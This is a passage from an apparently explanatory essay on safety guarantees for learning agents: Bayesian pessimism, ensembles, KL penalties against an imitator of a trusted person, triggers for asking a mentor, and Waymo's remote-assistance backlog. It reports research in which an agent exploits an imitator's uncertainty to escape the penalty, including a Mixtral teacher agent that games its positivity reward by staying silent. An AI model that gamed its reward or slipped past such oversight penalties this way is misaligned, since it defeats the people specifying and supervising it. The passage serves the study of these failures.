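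The safety half of the theorem depends less than it seems to on the hypothesis class containing the true environment. The proof uses μ_E, a twin of the true environment in which rewards stop after the event E. But if every hypothesis in the class has such a twin, the leading hypothesis has one that predicts exactly as well as it does until E happens. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will keep that twin in its set and avoid E even if the leading hypothesis is false. If the class is wrong, the main risk is to the other half of the theorem, since the agent may misjudge which actions yield high reward or never stop asking for help.

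### Would a handful of networks predict disaster?

The guarantee therefore depends mostly on the twins, and an ensemble is unlikely to contain one. Suppose that hypotheses predicting disaster after some event hold a thousandth of the posterior weight. A formal agent with β at 0.9999999 takes them into account. Five networks drawn at random from the posterior would include one only 0.5% of the time, and about 3,000 networks would be needed for a 95% chance of including one. If the hypotheses hold only a millionth of the weight, which is typical of an event that takes 20 bits to describe, the same chance would require about three million networks.

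Real ensembles probably do worse than random draws. Each network is fitted to the same records, and nothing in those records trains them to predict a disaster that has never happened. Their predictions do spread out away from the data. In the earlier example, five networks valued an unfamiliar action at between 4 and 15, which was enough to deter an agent that had a familiar action worth 10. If they had valued it at around 30 with the same spread, the agent would have taken it, whereas a twin would have stopped the agent however high the networks' estimates were.

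A designer can instead add the disaster by hand. MOReL does this by sending the agent to the HALT state after any unknown action. This amounts to a twin for the event "the agent has left familiar territory", and it is probably the closest practical version of the formal idea. But the protection depends on how accurately MOReL identifies unknown actions, which it does using ensemble disagreement.

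### An imitator that gives permission

Another shortcut is to let an agent pursue reward but penalise it for behaving unlike a trusted person. Nobody knows the exact probabilities of the person's actions, so the penalty compares the agent with an imitator, a network trained to predict what the person would do. Developers commonly fine-tune language models this way. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved that the guarantee can fail when an imitator replaces the person.

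The penalty is the KL divergence, which is the average, over what the agent does, of

ln( agent's probability / imitator's probability )

If the person would never take some action, a penalty based on the person's own probabilities would be infinite for an agent that took it. But an imitator is uncertain about what the person would do, so it gives the action some probability. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, the penalty for taking the action is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats (the unit for this penalty).

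The proof uses twins again, but here a hypothesis that the data cannot refute lets the agent act, whereas it gives Cohen and Hutter's agent a reason to hold back. An ideal Bayesian imitator must give some weight to the hypothesis that the person will behave as usual until some new event E and then pursue the maximum reward regardless of the consequences. No data from before E can rule this out. If the switch takes 20 extra bits to describe, the hypothesis keeps about a millionth of the weight, so the agent can follow it indefinitely for a single penalty of about 14 nats.

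More training data does little to solve this problem. The simplest new events eventually happen and stop being new, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They point out that developers of self-driving cars have faced a practical version of this problem, because new road conditions keep appearing even after enormous amounts of data.

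Another experiment used Mixtral, an open language model. The model played a student, and an agent trained from the same model played a teacher, whose reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation and learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. After a few silences, the imitator predicted more of them, so further silence used little of the budget.

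A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that the imitator would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 behaves like this. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the original model above the 10-nat agents 85% of the time and above the 20-nat agents 89% of the time. The agents' silence is a mild failure, and Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator, so the experiment supports the mechanism more than the full theorem.

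A pessimistic imitator restores the guarantee. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had already defined one in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It gives each action the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis about the person assigns to it, and asks the person with the remaining probability. If one hypothesis gives left and right probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives 0.6 and 0.4, the imitator uses 0.6 and 0.3 and asks 10% of the time. As long as the truth is among the leading hypotheses, an action the person would never take gets zero probability, so the agent cannot take it, whatever its budget.

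Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator for a large model. An ensemble might approximate it, but as with the missing twins, the ensemble might leave out a relevant kind of hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues are therefore reluctant to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant kind.

### Does the error bound survive optimisation?

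Offline pessimism doesn't need a hypothesis of disaster, but its penalty must be at least as large as the error at every state and action simultaneously. If the penalty is too small at even a few of them, the agent tends to find those few.

Suppose 100 actions all have a true value of 0, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. For any one action, a margin of 1.64 covers the overestimate 95% of the time. The agent subtracts this margin from every estimate and takes the action with the highest result, which is the one with the largest overestimate. The margin covers that overestimate only if it covers all 100 errors, which happens with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. With ten actions, the probability would be 60%, so considering fewer actions is one way to reduce this problem.

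When errors are this well behaved, a margin of 3.3 restores 95% confidence for 100 actions, and a margin of only 5.3 is enough for a million. But the designer has to know the standard deviation everywhere. If the errors for one of the 100 actions are ten times larger than the designer thinks, the agent will choose that action about 40% of the time even with the margin of 3.3, and will then overestimate it by nearly 10 on average.

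Trained agents look more like this last case. Singh found that the disagreement was far too small even one step ahead, and Vakalis found that it was unrelated to the error on random actions. The condition is untested for value networks.

The offline theorem also assumes that the agent takes the action with the highest penalised value. Jin and colleagues include a separate term for the loss when it doesn't. In deep reinforcement learning, a second network often chooses the actions and finds the maximum only approximately, so this term can add to the loss. An imperfect search can make the agent less exposed to errors in the estimates, but also worse at using the accurate ones.

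### Does the representation contain what matters?

No margin can help with something the agent's representation leaves out. In CoinRun, the representation seems to have left out the coin. Two situations might differ only in whether a coin is on the ledge ahead, so that the mentor would stop in one and jump in the other. If the representation maps both to the same point, the distance between them is zero, and local generalisation requires the mentor's two actions to be equally safe in either situation. They aren't, so local generalisation fails for every value of λ, and more data won't fix this.

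Plaut and colleagues' algorithm and the linear version of Jin and colleagues' method both depend on the right features. Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids this problem because its hypotheses can depend on the whole history of raw observations.

An agent cannot detect this failure by examining its own representation, because two situations with the same representation produce the same uncertainty. It needs another source of information, such as the raw image or a network trained for a different purpose. Triggers given raw observations usually did better in YRC-Bench, but they had been trained on the new tasks, so their training already included examples of what could go wrong. A network trained on many tasks is more likely to represent the coin than one trained only to run to the right, so large general models may meet this condition more often. None of the experiments on asking for help tested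 this directly.

### How many dangers slip through?

Suppose one step in 1,000 is dangerous, and the agent's trigger for asking for help catches 95% of the dangerous steps. In 100,000 steps, the agent meets about 100 dangerous ones, and the trigger misses about five. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing none is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. For a 99% chance of missing none, the trigger would have to catch 99.99% of the dangerous steps. If only one miss in ten ends in disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster rises to about 61%, which is still poor for anything irreversible.

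The misses are unlikely to be independent, because a network that misses one danger tends to miss others of the same kind. Suppose the 100 dangers come in 20 kinds, five of each, and the trigger catches either all or none of each kind. If it has an independent 95% chance of catching each kind, it still misses five dangers on average, but the chance that it catches all 100 rises to 36%. If all 100 dangers are of one kind, that chance is 95%, and the other 5% of the time the trigger misses every one.

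Shared causes therefore make a clean record both more likely and less informative. A trigger that has caught 100 dangers of one kind has passed only one independent test. Shared causes also make backup triggers less useful. Two independent triggers that each miss 5% of dangers would together miss only 0.25%, but two triggers trained on the same data might both miss nearly the same 5%. Similarly, copies of one agent in a thousand robots can all miss the same danger on the same day.

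The same applies when an agent combines pessimism with asking for help. If both use the same ensemble and its networks make similar predictions about a dangerous situation, the agent neither applies a penalty nor asks for help.

Lowering the threshold would catch more dangers but also cause more false alarms. If the trigger fires on only 1% of the safe steps, it makes 999 unnecessary requests and 95 necessary ones in 100,000 steps, so over 90% of the mentor's work is unnecessary.

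### A mentor with a queue

In the formal theories, the mentor always answers within the same step, but a real mentor may take longer. The driverless taxi company Waymo has people who answer its cars' requests for help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 of these remote assistance agents are on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. They respond only when a car asks, and the car may reject their advice. This works if few cars ask at once. If all 3,000 asked together and each answer took 30 seconds, the last car would wait about 21 minutes.

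Something like this happened on a smaller scale on 20 December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers and turned off many traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm the choice. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests for confirmation spiked and formed a backlog, and the delays added to congestion on already overloaded streets. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo eventually paused the service.

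The cars had a sensible reason to ask, and there were people to answer them, but one cause made many cars ask at the same time. Mentors are therefore most likely to run short in widespread, unusual events, which is also when agents most need them. Stopping to wait for an answer also did some harm, although it usually seems the cautious choice for a car.

Waymo responded by giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross more decisively. It described its confirmation rules as a precaution from the early days of the service, which it was now adjusting for a larger fleet. The change is reasonable if the cars handle dark signals well. The right threshold for asking therefore depends on how many people are available to answer and how uncertain the car is.

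Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out this dependence for a language model that can pass questions to a queue of experts. The best rule is to defer when

cost of an error × chance that the model is wrong > marginal cost of deferring

The right-hand side includes the delay that one more question causes for later ones. Suppose an error carries a penalty of 10 and the model has a 20% chance of being wrong, so answering has an expected penalty of 2. If deferring carries a penalty of 1 when the queue is short and 3 when it is long, the model should defer only when the queue is short. When the queue is full, it has to answer.

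The model's reliability is unknown at first, and the system can estimate it only from the questions it defers. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a lower confidence bound on the model's accuracy, which makes the system defer more while it has little evidence. An ordinary estimate could become too high by chance, and the system would then stop deferring and never correct the error. Their algorithm's total extra loss grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of questions. But this guarantee is about average loss, and it allows the model to answer risky questions when the experts are busy. It also assumes that the experts are always right.

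Real mentors sometimes give wrong advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a finding by US transport investigators that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote operator gave the car incorrect information. All seven companies that the office questioned had said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. None would disclose how often its cars ask for help, so outsiders can't tell how much the cars depend on it.

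Cohen and Hutter's theorem does not rule out such a mistake, because it does not restrict the mentor. Once the mentor has caused a bad event, the guarantee no longer covers that event. The theorem also assumes that the mentor chooses the action, whereas a remote operator may only confirm what the car proposes. This difference matters because, as Cohen and Hutter warn, people may fail to recognise that a complicated plan leads to disaster, even if they would never have come up with it themselves.

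Even a competent mentor can fail to help if the request comes too late. The agent in CoinRun mostly asked after it had passed the coin. When a car asks a remote operator for help, even a prompt request takes time to arrive. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey lists a worst-case one-way delay of 500 milliseconds for one company. A car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres in that time, before the operator has begun to think. Companies often program their cars to pull over if they lose contact, but this helps only if the car can do so safely by itself.

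### What a trained agent can still inherit

The theorems give sufficient conditions, so an agent that breaks one of them may still behave safely. In small problems, an agent may be able to meet all the conditions of offline pessimism. If there are few enough states and actions to list in a table, the designer can count the visits to each state-action pair and calculate a valid penalty. Yin and colleagues describe a penalty that depends on how much the outcomes vary, instead of on the largest possible return. Ignoring constants, with 400 visits and a largest possible return of 20, a penalty based on the largest return is about 1. If the outcomes have a standard deviation of 2, the penalty based on variation is about 0.1. An agent that manages the stock of a single product could plausibly have such a guarantee, as long as its table includes everything that affects demand.

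Weaker guarantees can hold for larger systems. Without any assumption about coverage, Xie and colleagues' pessimistic agent does about as well as whoever produced its data, although the guarantee has conditions on the class of value functions. Prinster and colleagues' method limits average harm by capping how far an agent departs from a safe policy. It doesn't need a correct model of the world, but it does need the safe policy's actual probabilities. These are available if the policy is a program. If the policy is a person's behavior, the designer needs an imitator, and the problem that Cohen and colleagues identified can return.

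The mentor doesn't always have to be accurate either. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that follows daily changes well but always forecasts too high. A learner that discovers the bias can subtract it and still benefit from asking. The guarantee requires that the learner sees the true outcome after every round and that asking does not change that outcome. These conditions suit forecasting better than driving, where a crash may be the learner's first feedback that its mentor is bad.

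An agent can also be much safer without any proof. Suppose a trigger catches 95 of 100 dangers and the mentor handles 90% of those correctly. About 14 or 15 dangers then go unhandled instead of 100, even though the mentor is fallible and the uncertainty estimates have no guarantee. When mistakes are recoverable and their harms simply add up, as with dropped parcels, this gives most of the possible benefit. When a single mistake is irreversible, the agent is still very likely to make one, but it will probably take longer.
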